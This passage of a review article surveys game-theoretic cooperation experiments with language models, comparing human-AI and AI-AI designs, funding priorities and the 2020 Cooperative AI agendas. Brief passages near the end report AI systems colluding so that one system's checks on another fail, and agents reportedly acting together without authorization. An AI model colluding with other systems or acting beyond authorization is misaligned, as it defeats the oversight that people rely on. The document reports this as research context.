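# Human-AI and AI-AI cooperation in language-model experiments since 2023

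## What the 2020 agendas said about who cooperates with whom

Parties cooperate when they find a way of acting that leaves all of them better off than if they had acted separately. Economists and psychologists study cooperation with small games played for money, in which each player's earnings depend partly on what the others choose. AI researchers adopted many of these games, at first for programs that learned one game at a time by trial and error. Since 2023 they have also used language models as players. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and reply in ordinary language. They need no special training to read the rules, pick a move and negotiate the terms.

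Experimenters can pair a language model with other models, which is cheap and quick, or with people, which requires recruiting and paying them. Four research agendas on AI and cooperation appeared in 2020, before conversational models came into wide use. All four dealt with people as well as machines, but they differed a good deal in how much attention they gave people and what kinds of cooperation involving people they discussed.

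### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

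Each player earns half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, they get nothing, though they could have had a point each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, cooperation can last because each can punish the other's defection in later rounds. The best-known rule for this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.

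Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, follows earlier work in measuring two separate reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates (1.5 − 1 in the table). Fear is what a player saves by defecting when the partner defects too (0 − (−0.5)). The prisoner's dilemma has both, while a related game, the Stag Hunt, has only fear. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who goes alone loses 1.2, and anyone who settles for a hare gets 0. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt either animal expects −0.1 from the stag and so chooses the hare. The distinction is useful when the partner is a machine, because a person may defect because they do not trust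 it or because they do not mind taking advantage of it, and these would call for different remedies.

With more than two players the usual test is the public goods game. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and puts some part *c* of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *r* and shares it out equally, whoever paid in. Player *i* therefore earns

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + r(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n

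*Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, a study with Brazilian students, used a game in which four players each start with 20 tokens and can contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally. If nobody contributes, everybody keeps 20. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each player gets 40. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 120, so the three end with 30 each and the holdout with 50. Each contributed token returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to the player who contributed it.

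The dilemma exists as long as *r* lies between 1 and the number of players, a condition that *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* gives in general form. The Brazilian study also had a treatment in which *r* rose to 6 in every second round. In those rounds a purely selfish player should contribute everything, because each token returns 1.5 tokens to the player who contributes it. Group size alone does not change the selfish prediction if the return on a token stays the same. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, players got back 0.3 of each token they contributed in groups of both 10 and 100, so the predicted contribution was zero in both. People usually contribute something anyway, but less as the rounds go by.

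In bargaining games, players divide something that exists only if they agree. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100. Any price in between creates a joint gain of 40, and the price determines only how they split it. If both hide their limits and hold out too long, they lose that gain. The simplest version is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject unfair offers, as Clifton notes, so a machine would misjudge them if it relied on the textbook solution, in which the responder cares only about money and accepts any positive offer.

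In coordination games with a shared goal, the players' only difficulty is fitting their actions together. Two friends looking for an evening when both are free have this problem. So do players of Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own and share one score, and Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together.

In common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, whatever helps one player helps the others. In mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and bargaining, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Strictly speaking, the Stag Hunt is also a mixed-motive game, because a hunter whose partner deserts loses out, while the deserter does not. Chess is a game of pure conflict, so its players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

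Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had spent too much of its effort on pure conflict. To measure this, they used keywords to sort papers by type of game, a method they admit is rough, and compared what different fields cite. Work on conflicting interests made up around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues did not sort the papers by whether the players were people or machines.

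### Three research communities and a forecast

Dafoe and his co-authors, most of whom worked at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, began drafting *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2019 and prepared it for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They proposed a field, Cooperative AI, for research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The kind of party doing the cooperating is one of four dimensions along which they divided the subject. On that dimension they found separate research communities for cooperation within human groups, among artificial agents, and between human and artificial partners. (They mention states and firms as well, which have their own literatures.)

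Dafoe and colleagues distinguished cooperation among machines from cooperation among people because the two are likely to work differently. Programs can exchange far more information per second than people can. They may also follow the principles of rational choice more closely and respond more finely to each other's strategies. They may develop codes that outsiders cannot read, and they may do well only with partners who play within a narrow range of strategies. Learning algorithms also have a record of solving problems in ways nobody wanted. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that cooperation among artificial agents might produce solutions, good or bad, that human communities do not show.

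By the same reasoning, a machine that does well with other machines may fail with people, and this is the part of the 2020 paper that matters most for later experiments with language models. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars that performed well around other autonomous vehicles but had trouble with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at an intersection. A driver who inches forward is claiming the right of way, and a car whose partners never did that has had little chance to learn a response. The paper includes no measurement with the example, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how common it is. The paper advised that machines for human partners should take account of how people actually decide and what they expect, including their mental shortcuts, their culture and whether they can read a machine's movements.

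The 2020 agendas returned to human partners when they discussed communication. Communication depends on common ground, the background knowledge that both sides take for granted, and the agendas called establishing it between humans and machines "perhaps the greatest challenge". In 2020, that challenge still included building a useful chatbot. Language models have since removed much of this obstacle, at least for ordinary conversation. The remaining problem, which is harder to notice in a chat, is whether a person and a machine that understand each other's sentences can also trust each other's promises when their interests differ.

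The paper also has a figure showing six arrangements for cooperation, including two people, a person with an AI agent, and two human-AI teams. According to the caption, advances in AI will allow the centre of cooperation to move "down" from the teams to the AI-AI pair, as in coordination between Level V self-driving cars, which need no human driver under any conditions. No caption specifically mentions a person dealing directly with somebody else's machine, though the arrangement with two teams could include it.

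Dafoe and colleagues forecast where cooperation will take place, but they did not say when the move would happen or how complete it would be. Researchers who expect it soon have reason to study how models cooperate with each other, while those who expect people and machines to interact for a long time have reason to study mixed groups. The paper's example about intersections supports the second approach.

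### One principal or several

"Human-AI cooperation" can mean two different things, which Dafoe and colleagues called vertical and horizontal problems. A vertical problem has a single principal, the person whose wishes the machine ought to serve. Getting an assistant program to book the flight its owner actually wants is a vertical problem. A horizontal problem has several principals whose preferences all count. If the program then haggles with a hotel's booking system, the traveller and the hotel are both principals, and the program becomes a delegate, an AI system that bargains on behalf of a person who bears the result.

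"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" centers the field on horizontal cooperation, among parties whose preferences are taken as given. This largely excludes work on AI alignment, which tries to give a machine the preferences its principal intends. Once alignment succeeds, the person and the machine have a pure common interest, which the paper treats as an edge case among cooperation problems. It criticizes research on alignment and human-machine interaction for giving relatively little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

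When a programmer and a model fix software together in an experiment, that is human-AI cooperation in the vertical sense. Even a very good experiment of this kind provides little evidence about whether the same programmer would split a sum of money fairly with a model, or believe an offer from a competitor's model.

The 2020 agenda that put the most emphasis on people was mainly about vertical problems, those between people and AI systems. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020), a short white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises American policymakers on computing research. They recommended a federally funded programme on AI and cooperation, and opened with the need for people to work cooperatively with AI systems instead of just handing decisions over to them. Of their five groups of questions, three concern people and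 machines directly: how to build systems that work in a team with people, how to learn what people want, and how people keep control. Of the other two, one covers AI systems made of cooperating modules, such as those in a car, and the other covers markets and the design of rules for self-interested agents.

Dafoe and colleagues fairly described the white paper as focusing mostly on human-machine cooperation, but Bertino and colleagues expected many of these relationships to be asymmetric, with the human ultimately in control. Their example about preferences also involves only one principal, whose wishes conflict. A person eats a candy bar today and believes they should go to the gym tomorrow, and an AI system that learns only from behaviour will promote the candy bar. The paper gives much less space to conflict between parties, such as the concern that a system able to predict people could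 also manipulate them for somebody else's benefit.

Clifton's January 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk starts instead with AI-AI cooperation. It aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning systems that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It discusses people mainly in "Humans in the loop", one of its six substantive parts. Clifton argues there that if people supervise such systems or use them as tools, human responses will decide how opportunities for cooperation and conflict turn out. Those responses often differ from what game theory predicts, as they do in the ultimatum game.

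Clifton then asks specific questions, most of which could only be answered by experiments in which people face machines. One is when people become convinced that an artificial agent will keep a commitment, and how they act once they are. In ordinary games, people tend to assume that their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do, and Clifton asks whether this changes when the opponent is a computer they believe to be highly intelligent. Another question is how sensitive the behaviour is to the size of the stakes. Clifton also wanted existing experiments on threats and other costly failures extended to people and AI systems, and had a separate list of questions about AI delegates, mostly about threats against them or the people they serve. Although its main concern was AI-AI conflict, Clifton's agenda contains the most detailed request for horizontal experiments with people.

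One of Clifton's questions is what such an experiment can tell us about later behaviour, given that attitudes towards machines may shift as people get used to them. A measurement of trust in artificial agents from 2020 might be out of date by 2026 even if the experiment was sound.

The remaining agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), orders its research directions by the number of people and of AI systems involved, from single/single (one person, one system) to multi/multi. People delegate tasks to machines throughout, so the agenda starts with the vertical case and adds conflicts among several principals as the numbers grow. Dafoe and others published a shorter comment in *Nature* in 2021. According to a summary by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, it treats AI-AI cooperation, AI-human cooperation, and AI tools that help people cooperate with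 each other as separate categories.

None of the 2020 agendas proposed a share of research effort for each kind of pairing, so they don't support the claim that the field promised people an equal share. Critics who think later work has neglected people can still fairly point out that the subject explicitly included cooperation between people and machines from the start, and that Dafoe and colleagues warned about applying results from machine partners to human ones.

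### Telling the experiments apart

A public goods game can be used for three different kinds of experiment. In AI-AI play, every player is an AI system, as when four language models share a pot. In a side-by-side comparison, four people share one pot, four models share another, and the researcher compares their contributions. This can show whether models give as much as people do, but not how people treat models or how models respond to people, because no person's earnings depend on what a model does. In mixed play, at least one person and one AI system take part in the same game and affect each other's payoffs, as when two people and two models pay into a single pot.

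Machine partners in experiments with people differ just as much. A live language model produces its moves or messages during the game, so it can respond to what the person has just written. A scripted partner follows a rule the experimenter fixed beforehand, such as tit-for-tat. Every participant faces the same rule, which makes the results easier to interpret, but participants can't persuade the partner to change it. With a pretended machine, participants believe they face a computer, but the moves come from another person or from a list the experimenter prepared.

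A study with a pretended machine can cleanly measure the machine penalty, the amount by which people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be a person. If the moves are identical and only the label changes, any difference in how people play must come from the label. But such a study includes no AI system, and it isn't mixed play. It measures an attitude people already have, which a live model might then confirm or weaken over several rounds of conversation.

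Another detail to look for in any report of mixed play is who gets the machine's winnings. A model has no use for money, and its points may lapse when the session ends. A participant who knows this can take everything from the machine without making any person poorer. If the points go to another participant or to a company, there is a second principal behind the machine and the problem is fully horizontal. Participants might therefore reasonably play two experiments differently even if the payoff tables are the same.

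## Whether the experiments mostly set models against models

In most of the language-model game experiments on published lists, no person played with a model. Some of these experiments had models play each other, but others gave the model a scripted opponent or only described a game and asked the model what it would choose. The lists are short, and their compilers picked the studies for other purposes, so they can't show what share of all experiments had models play each other.

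Nobody seems to have published a count of these experiments by who took part, and the broad surveys classify them in other ways. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, separate games in which players mainly choose from games in which they mainly talk. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, group systems by whether the players' goals agree, conflict or do some of both. Titles don't reliably show who took part either. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* has the subtitle "A Study of Human-AI Competition in Auctions", but computer agents stood in for the human bidders.

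### A small count

Two lists that others compiled give enough detail for a rough count. A study counts as mixed play here only if a person played in the same game as a language model. Writing a model's instructions doesn't count as playing.

*Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reviews simulations in which a language model decides what each simulated person does. It includes a table of experiments with model players in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game, the public goods game and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The table has 39 entries but covers 27 papers, because a paper appears once for each game it used. Two of the 27, both by Lorè and Heydari in 2023, may be versions of the same work.

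Lu and colleagues describe nine of these papers in their text, and none of the nine includes a human player. Six put several model agents into a game together. In one, Lai and colleagues linked copies of Claude 2.1 in a network and made one of them contribute nothing to a public good. Its direct neighbours then cut their own contributions considerably, and the neighbours' neighbours cut theirs by less. In a similar experiment by Huang and colleagues with GPT-3.5, the other agents instead gave more to make up for the free rider.

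The other three papers don't set models against models. Phelps and Russell had GPT-3.5 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a simple scripted program. Aher and colleagues used models to simulate the subjects of well-known experiments. Brookins and DeBacker told GPT-3.5 the payoffs of a single prisoner's dilemma, asked it to pretend to be human, and recorded its answer, so there was no opponent. The model cooperated 65.4% of the time, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of human experiments.

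The other list is more useful for this question because it has a column for where each study's human data came from. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, compiled it to argue that models are poor substitutes for people in strategic games. It covers 15 studies from 2022 to 2026, which divide as follows:

| Source of the human data | Studies |
|---|---|
| People played against a language model | 1 |
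| People took part, but the entry does not say how | 1 |
| Earlier experiments or other reference data | 11 |
| None | 2 |

Teo introduces all 15 as direct comparisons between models and human subjects, but two had no human data. The largest set of human data, in a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, came from 88,595 people on MobLab, an online platform for economics games. The study used these data as a benchmark for the models, so they do not count as mixed play.

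The one clear case is *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), by Barak and Costa-Gomes. They used a guessing game called the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same, everyone picks zero. The same people played against both humans and models, and they picked significantly lower numbers against the models. The study is evidence that people adjust to a machine opponent, but because the game is competitive, it is only indirect evidence about cooperation.

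The unclear case is the work of Akata and colleagues on repeated two-player games. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 version and describe models playing each other. Teo cites a 2025 version and quotes its phrase "actual human players", which probably means people played with the models but could refer to a side-by-side comparison of people and models.

The two lists contain 33 different studies, nine of which appear on both. Either Lu and colleagues' text or Teo's table describes the design of 20 of these, at least in part. A person played with a model in one of the 20 (5%) and probably in a second, which would make it 10%. The other 13 appear in the review's table without a description, so the count excludes them.

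These figures are probably too low for the field as a whole. Lu and colleagues aimed to review work that uses models "in place of real subjects", so they had little reason to collect experiments in which people interacted with a model. They also say they did not aim to be comprehensive, and their review dates from August 2024. Teo asked whether models choose as people do, which researchers can test without having the two interact. A study of how people treat a model may not answer that question. Teo also took many details from abstracts, where a small human experiment is easy to leave out.

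Both lists miss some easily found studies in which people play with models. *GLEE* (2024), a framework for testing models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, includes one set of games between models and another between people and models. Feng and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Liao and colleagues in which a model trained against itself, then cooperated and competed with people. In a 2026 study by Chen and Huang, human retailers bargained with model suppliers.

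The count therefore supports the claim that researchers who ask whether models behave like people seldom put people and models in the same game. It is much weaker evidence about researchers who set out to study how people deal with machines. Lu and colleagues thought in 2024 that earlier work had relatively neglected both games between people and computers and games among computers, so the imbalance they saw was not between those two.

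### How the model-only designs work

In some experiments the researchers had a good reason to leave people out. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied what happens when a buying firm and a selling firm both hand a negotiation to a language model. The buyer knows how strong demand for the product is, but the seller doesn't. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and in the main design a deal loses value with each round. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 of these negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some models faced copies of themselves, and others faced a weaker or stronger model from the same developer or a model from a rival developer.

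The benchmark was the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a solution from game theory in which each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers and then does the best it can. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and, before losses from delay, obtained 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the equilibrium, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain to delay, depending on how patient the parties were. The weakest group of models also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

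The division of the gain depended heavily on which models were playing. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer's share ranged from 44% to 54% across Google's models in these games, but Google's strongest model got 67% when it bought from other companies' strongest models. If switching to another company's model can change the result that much, there is little reason to expect the figures to hold when the partner is a person.

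Liang and Xu also told both sides how patient each was supposed to be. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A human buyer has their own level of patience, which the seller has to guess. That difference would matter in a study of people and models, but AI-AI play is the right design for this one because Liang and Xu wanted to see how the models bargain without people adapting to them, and whether each model serves the firm it bargains for.

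Other studies compare models with people more directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a public goods experiment with human participants that Gürerk and colleagues had published in 2006. Seven model agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without that option, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group.

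Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing other agents. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. If everyone joined this group, contributed everything and sanctioned nobody, each agent ended the round with 52 tokens. If everyone contributed nothing, each ended with 40.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested ordinary language models alongside reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives some of their results. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

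| Players | Mean contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
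| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Their results for o3-mini complicate the stronger claim that reasoning causes free-riding, because it contributed more on average when it reasoned more. However, it also earned less. At the highest reasoning setting, it earned less than the 40 tokens available to a group in which nobody contributes, probably because its agents spent so much on punishing each other. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

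The row for people should also be read with caution, because Gürerk's participants played among themselves nearly two decades earlier and some of their figures cover a different part of the game. The 92.9% of people who chose the group with sanctions is the share in the final rounds, after people had gradually moved there, while the 98.5% for DeepSeek-V3 is an average over all 15 rounds. The study therefore allows only a loose comparison. It suggests that people enforce cooperation mainly by punishing and most ordinary models do it by rewarding. We don't know what would happen in a group containing both, and the models' rewards and the people's punishments might work badly together.

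Despite its title, the third design, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), is mainly a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and 240 scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. A player who defected on a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best scripted strategies. Most of this study doesn't set language models against each other either.

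Only ten people played. Each faced an opponent with a fixed strategy, an opponent that switched strategy partway through, and the best-performing model from the tournament, so the study counts as mixed play under the rule above. The participants cooperated in 69.1% of their moves against the model, 78.5% against the fixed strategy, and 62.3% against the opponent that switched.

These numbers are weak evidence because the paper reports its results inconsistently. Singh and colleagues write that people maintained higher cooperation rates than the model after an opponent switched strategy, but their table gives 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. They also write in one place that the models adapted to a switch as well as people or better, and in another that the models adapted worse. According to the table, people took 5.4 rounds to adapt and the model took 3.7.

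The reported earnings are also puzzling. Someone who cooperates in 78.5% of rounds can earn at most 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of at most 3.43. Singh and colleagues report 4.12 for these participants, so they must have used a different scale or made a mistake. With ten participants and these inconsistencies, the study is better evidence that mixed play happens than of its outcomes.

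### Studies and games

The share of experiments involving people depends heavily on whether one counts studies or games. In Singh and colleagues' tournament, a model played each of the 240 strategies 20 times, for a total of 4,800 games for a single model. If each of the ten participants played the model once, there were ten games between a person and a model. A count of studies would classify this paper as mixed, but mixed games made up about 0.2% of the total even if the tournament included only one model.

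AI-AI studies can be far larger than that. Liang and Xu cite a 2026 competition in which Vaccaro and colleagues ran 182,812 negotiations between AI agents. The 286 people who took part wrote instructions for the agents and did not bargain themselves. Liang and Xu's own study adds 9,840 negotiations, for a total of 192,652. With these two studies included, any count of games across the field would be almost entirely AI-AI play, whatever the other studies did.

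This mostly reflects cost. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers who use models don't have to recruit, schedule or pay anyone. The number of games can also overstate the amount of evidence. Running the same two models with the same instructions another thousand times gives a more precise estimate of how they behave under those instructions, but it doesn't show whether they would behave the same way if the instructions were worded differently. Lu and colleagues report that even word order and formatting can change a model's choices.

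Counting games can also overstate human participation. *RuleSmith* (2026), a study that used language models to balance the rules of a strategy game, includes 120 games between people and models. Three of the paper's authors played all of them, 40 each. They won 91.7% of their games against the smaller of two models and 80% against the larger. The games were competitive, so they measured playing strength rather than cooperation.

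Mixed play is better measured by the number of different people who interacted with a live language model and could gain or lose by what it did. The study by Singh and colleagues had at most ten such people, *RuleSmith* had three, and the much larger studies by Liang and Xu and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had none.

### What one funder supports

Funding is another sign of what researchers intend to study. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving advanced AI, listed 12 grants on its website in December 2024. Its short summaries allow a rough division by the part people play:

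| Part that people play | Grant holders |
|---|---|
| They talk with the models under study | Jaques and Levine |
| They may be among the players | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt; Chakraborty and Wellman |
| They judge the agents' behaviour or supply preferences | Gerstenberg and Sadigh; Procaccia |
| The summary mentions no human participants | Conitzer; Hadfield-Menell; Khan; Halpern; Barfuss; Gerstgrasser and Parkes; Kleiman-Weiner |

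Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000, the third-largest grant and roughly a seventh of the money, to build a test of how language models negotiate, deceive and cooperate in conversation with people. Theirs was the only one of the 12 projects that clearly planned to study people and models together. Many of the others don't involve language models at all. They are about game theory or programs that learn by trial and error, and a theorist studying how agents might signal their intentions has no obvious use for human participants. The summaries describe plans, so a project may have recruited people later without the foundation updating its page.

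By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published five more grants. Under one of them, Finale Doshi-Velez will test an AI system with lay users and with teams of humanitarian negotiators. The system helps people prepare to negotiate with other people but doesn't take part in the negotiation, so this isn't mixed play.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* describes multi-agent problems as typically including "multiple artificial agents, or multiple human agents and at least one artificial agent". Two people and a model sharing a public good fit this description, and so do two models with no people. One person playing a prisoner's dilemma with one model does not, since there is only one of each.

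The word "typically" allows some exceptions, and the foundation's stated exclusions don't quite cover a person and a model bargaining over money. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, the vertical problem that Dafoe and colleagues also set aside in 2020. But the two bargainers have different goals, and the foundation says the most important failures of cooperation arise between parties with different goals. It gives lower priority to common-interest games.

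A small change could make the experiment fit the foundation's description. If the model's winnings go to another participant, the game has two people with something at stake and one AI system between them. An applicant could reasonably make this argument, though the foundation doesn't say in its published guidance whether it would accept it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call moves further towards AI-AI interaction. According to *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the partners will give up to $10 million for work on the risks of large populations of AI agents deployed by different people and organisations. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation and ARIA is a British public research agency. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the research agenda, which covers test environments, the behaviour of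 agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust each other, and oversight. People appear in the agenda mainly as overseers who need to understand what the agents are doing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out AI that helps people cooperate with one another, which would probably exclude the humanitarian project if it applied today. It also rules out training methods that make a single agent more cooperative if researchers test the result only on that agent or in pairs. It excludes classical games unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to populations of agents that use language, tools and lasting memory.

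A simple prisoner's dilemma between a person and a model would probably not meet that last condition, but neither would most of the AI-AI experiments in Lu and colleagues' table. The call favours large and realistic systems over small games, whoever plays them. Its sponsors say they left some topics out because other programmes already pursue them, so exclusion from the call is weak evidence that they consider a topic unimportant.

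## Four views on whether the imbalance matters

The shortage of experiments that mix people and AI models is a problem only if researchers need something from them that other experiments can't provide. Some researchers think they do, because people and models together may behave in ways that neither does alone. Others put AI-AI interaction first because they expect the worst failures there. Two other possibilities are that experiments with models can stand in for experiments with people, and that economists and psychologists already run the mixed experiments, so AI researchers need not repeat them.

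The groups of people who hold these views overlap. Iyad Rahwan, David Parkes and Michael Wellman helped write both a well-known 2019 call to study people and machines together and the main recent report on the dangers of interacting AI agents.

### AI-AI interaction is the urgent case

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for studying AI systems that interact with each other. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation by more than 40 authors, argues that researchers have neglected the risks of these interactions, partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare and partly because even a single AI system poses many unsolved problems.

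They describe three ways in which a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may not fit their actions together (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may settle on an outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none (conflict). Agents that should compete may instead cooperate at others' expense (collusion).

Making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't rule out these problems. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose one later and cancel the rest. This serves the owner, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use. People could always have done this by telephone, but it would have taken them much longer.

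Speed makes the problem worse. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume rose to almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Researchers later concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. A firm can't easily slow its program down enough for a person to step in, because it would lose out to firms with faster programs.

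Sometimes the owner has a reason to shut people out, because a threat or a promise is more convincing if nobody can call it off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. AI agents could let many more parties bind themselves like this, and on more complicated conditions. Two parties might then make commitments that can't both be kept without disaster.

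Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check another's work, and these fail if the two collude. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, hoped instead that cooperative AI systems would jointly restrain those that seek power. They rated research on cooperation as highly neglected but hard to make progress on. Both possibilities concern how AI systems treat each other, so an experiment in which a person bargains with a model would provide little evidence about either.

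Some evidence suggests that models handle shared problems badly. In a 2024 test cited by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, but in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described large numbers of agents working together without authorization.

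All this supports more research on groups of AI agents, but it doesn't yet show that such research should come before mixed play. Hammond and colleagues contrast research on groups of agents with safety research on single systems, not with experiments involving people. One of their seven risk factors, commitment and trust, also explicitly covers dealings between people and AI.

Some of their most serious examples involve people too. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. Studying how such systems behave with each other would not have explained that decision. Anyone who ranks AI-AI play above mixed play must therefore also predict that people will soon drop out of most interactions that matter.

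### People and machines together need their own experiments

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in different surroundings. They divided the subject into single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. They considered the mixed case one of the most difficult and most important.

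Rahwan and colleagues' main reason was feedback between people and algorithms. People use an algorithm's output to make decisions, those decisions become training data for the algorithm, and the new version influences their next decisions. A study that holds one side fixed misses this loop. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted longer studies, since machines may gradually change how people treat each other.

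Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, explain more exactly why results from separate groups may not add up. They distinguish three orders of difference between mixed groups and groups of people:

- First-order differences arise because machines act differently from people. They change the outcome even if nobody knows that machines are present.
- Second-order differences arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines also interact with each other.
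- Third-order differences arise because everyone influences everyone else. People who merely suspect that some players are machines may change how they behave, and watching machines interact may change how people treat one another.

A made-up example shows how much these effects can change a result. In the public goods game, suppose there are four players with 20 tokens each and the pot doubles. Four people playing together settle at contributing 10 tokens each. Four models start at 16, and each then contributes the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round, so they stay at 16 when they play together. Someone who saw only these two results might expect two people and two models to contribute about 13 on average.

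Suppose that people contribute only 4 when they know that machines share the pot. The models contribute 16 in the first round, then 8, 5.3 and 4.4, and settle at 4. Everyone ends up with 24 tokens a round, compared with 30 in the group of people and 36 in the group of models. No one could have predicted that the mixed group would do worse than both by comparing the two separate groups.

Something similar happened in a real experiment cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues, a cooperative game about forming groups. Mixed groups did worse than groups made up only of people or only of programs. The programs had learned from human behaviour, but they used information less efficiently and adapted more slowly. In another experiment, though, programs that sometimes acted at random helped a network of people coordinate when it might otherwise have got stuck. Conflicts became rarer even between people,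 and the effect held when participants knew they were dealing with machines.

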